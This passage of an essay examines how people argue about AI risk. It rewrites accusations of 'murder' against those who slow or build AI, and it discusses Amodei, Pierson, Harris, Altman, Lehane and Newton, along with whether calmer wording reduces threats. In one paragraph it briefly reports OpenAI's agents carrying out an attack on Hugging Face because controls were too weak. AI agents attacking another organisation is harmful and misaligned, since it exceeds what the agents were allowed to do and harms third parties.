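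The slogan "if no one builds it, everyone dies" is also acceptable, but it can mislead because "everyone dies" means something different in the book title it inverts, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Without superintelligence, people now alive would die one by one over about a century, most of them old, whereas the book title refers to everyone dying at around the same time, with no children left.

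### Rewriting two accusations

The table below has reworded versions of Andreessen's claim and a matching accusation against AI developers. That accusation is Mowshowitz's own example of what people shouldn't say about superintelligence.

| Step | Slowing AI | Building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and the preventable deaths are "a form of murder". | "Anyone who is trying to build it is a mass murderer." |
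| Remove the verdict | People who slow AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented. | People who build superintelligence will cause everyone's death. |
| Name the policy, not the person | Anthropic's six-week training delay will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. | Launching superintelligence with today's safety methods would lead to everyone's death. |
| Add the probability and the opposing risk | The delay will probably make powerful AI arrive two or three days later. If AI has an even chance of preventing half of all deaths, this will lead to about 85,000 to 130,000 expected deaths. The delay will save more people than that if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.002 percentage points. | Launching superintelligence today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. A year of safety research would cut this to 18%, saving 164 million expected lives, but the later arrival of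 cures would lead to about 15.5 million expected deaths. |

The delay of two or three days is Lifland's estimate for dangerous capabilities, applied here to cures. The probabilities are only examples, and speakers should replace them with their own.

Without the verdict, neither sentence claims that anyone acted wrongly, which a death toll can't establish by itself. A safety advocate could now accept the sentence about slowing AI and still defend the slowdown. The other sentence changes more, because the original calls people mass murderers before anyone has died, while the new version is a prediction. The new wording does omit a belief held by people like Flanigan, that officials wrong the patients they keep from medicines. But she can say that in a separate sentence and give her reasons, as she does in her book.

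A speaker who names the policy has to pick one, and people can then estimate how long that particular training delay, for example, will hold AI back. They can't check a claim about "any deceleration". The claim often becomes less dramatic, since a six-week delay leads to far fewer deaths than a ten-year ban. The sentence about superintelligence also becomes narrower, because it leaves open whether better safety methods would make a launch safe. Someone who thinks no method available in the next few decades would work should say so.

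However, leaving people out can hide who is responsible. Biilmann (2026), in *Natural pacing through human accountability*, complains that people discuss AI risk as though technology would cause a disaster without human involvement. For example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack as "secret AI civilizations". Biilmann objects that this obscures the role of the researchers who ran the agents without strong enough controls. He runs the software company Netlify, and says that if its employees attacked a competitor, even by accident, he could hardly blame the computers.

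Biilmann's objection is a good reason to say who made a decision, but not to call them a murderer. The sentence about the training delay already names Anthropic. Naming the company is usually enough, and probably safer than naming an employee, since people in the experiments punished identified wrongdoers more harshly.

The last step changes the meaning most because it turns each sentence into a comparison between two groups of people who might die. It also shows how large a cut in risk would change the speaker's mind.

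In his November essay, Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the danger depends on what developers and governments do. The sentence about superintelligence therefore gives one probability for launching now and another for launching after a year of research.

The final versions look more precise than the evidence allows, and they are too long for a placard. In a slogan or a headline, people can probably do no better than name the policy without blaming anyone. A speech or an article has room for the numbers. They don't have to be reassuring, and someone who thinks a launch would be 95% likely to kill everyone should give that figure.

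### People who have lost something to delay

Amodei has a personal reason to resent slow medical progress. His father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long illness, and Amodei, then a graduate student in theoretical physics, switched to biology. Within four years of the death, according to a profile in the newsletter Big Technology, a breakthrough allowed doctors to cure 95% of cases of the disease, which had previously killed half of patients.

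In a July 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that whoever found the cure had saved many people but "could have saved even more" by finding it a few years earlier. He didn't blame anyone for the delay. He was angry at people who called him a doomer and claimed he wanted to slow things down, because he thought he understood better than almost anyone how urgently patients need new treatments.

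At the time, Amodei said he warned about AI's risks "so that we don't have to slow down", but that he would favour slowing down a lot if models advanced a few more years without better methods for controlling them. His September 2026 essay did call for slower progress. In it, he mentioned his father's death again and wrote that he had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. So he still believed that delay can harm families after he changed his mind about the pace of AI.

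Amodei's language about opponents was less careful. In the interview he said that some of the people cheering for acceleration on Twitter "completely lack any moral credibility", and that he didn't get the sense they cared. Mowshowitz's rules would require much better evidence before Amodei questioned their sincerity. Separately, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei's essays open with AI's great potential and assert that things can turn out well without arguing for it. A sentence about the benefits is more useful if it gives readers some reason to believe in them.

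In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, Emma Pierson, an AI professor whom Amodei once mentored, writes that a mutation gives her a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40. She was 35 when she wrote the article and had recently had her ovaries removed. She still hopes that more powerful AI will be delayed, partly because she doubts that it will cure cancer soon, and partly because institutions aren't ready for its other effects.

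Her essay shows that a patient can take the harm from delay seriously, expect to suffer some of it, and still want AI slowed. She can't speak for other patients, and someone with months to live might choose differently.

Tristan Harris, whose mother died of cancer in 2018, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry. He says that if superintelligence really could cure cancer, anyone who wanted to slow it, even because of serious risks, would be "essentially letting people die". But he questions whether it could. His wording is milder than Andreessen's, since letting someone die isn't necessarily murder. Bostrom's comparison of AI to risky heart surgery is milder still, because it presents waiting as dangerous without blaming anyone.

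### Altman, Lehane and Newton

Hours after the firebomb hit his gate, Altman asked people in a post to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" while they debated AI. A week later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reports that Lehane wanted the industry to explain how AI would benefit people and their families. Lehane criticised extreme optimists as well as pessimists, but he called the pessimists "doomers" with a "very negative and dark view of humanity", which is unlikely to calm the debate.

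The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, answered Altman in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. He pointed out that AI executives had themselves spent years alarming the public. In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Newton asked whether people who believed these warnings shouldn't be expected to "(non-violently) freak out".

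Newton is right that the executives helped create the fear. But the statements he quotes are predictions and warnings that don't accuse anyone of murder, so Altman could consistently ask people to stop making accusations. He would be inconsistent only if he wanted them to stop making predictions like his own. He probably didn't mean that, since he also called the fear of AI "justified" in his post.

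Newton's other criticism is harder to answer. Altman wants people to settle their disagreements democratically, but OpenAI has repeatedly opposed laws that would regulate it. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. People have less reason to moderate their language if they think the companies will block whatever they politely ask for.

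### Objections to calmer language

Milder words can hide how much is at stake. Readers of a report on the "costs" of a delay may think of money when its author means deaths. Saying "deaths" avoids this, but some speakers will still feel that they are leaving out the most important truth. Larry Kramer called Fauci's decisions murder, and Fauci later said this got his attention. Under Mowshowitz's rules, Kramer would have had only his list of untested drugs. The list was the part Fauci could act on, but he might never have read it if Kramer had been polite.

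Requests for restraint can also become demands for silence. Mowshowitz quotes a social media user who summarised some critics' attitude: either no new technology can threaten humanity's existence, or nobody is allowed to say that one does. A useful test is to ask the critic for an acceptable way to state the same danger. If Krishnan or Weissmann could suggest one, they would be asking for better wording, but if they rejected every version, even one that gave a probability and blamed nobody, they would be asking people to stop discussing extinction. Safety advocates should pass the same test when an accelerationist says that a ten-year ban would probably lead to a great many deaths.

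There seems to be no direct evidence that changing the wording reduces threats. Abrams recommends less apocalyptic language but doesn't cite a study that tested it, and the experiments on violent metaphors and blame measured people's attitudes or their behaviour in games. Abrams also reports that before the attack, Daniel Moreno-Gama told podcast journalists that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". That prediction gives a rough probability and blames no one, as Mowshowitz recommends, but if the prosecutors are right, Moreno-Gama still tried to kill Altman. Better wording also wouldn't have stopped the man who threatened Anthropic over a refund.

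Testing whether calmer wording reduces threats would be difficult because threats are so rare. Suppose a campaign sent an accusing message to 10 million people and a calmer one to another 10 million. If one in a million recipients of the accusing message responded with a threat, and the calmer wording halved that rate, the campaign would expect ten threats from the first group and five from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers could count insults more easily, but fewer insults wouldn't necessarily mean fewer attacks.
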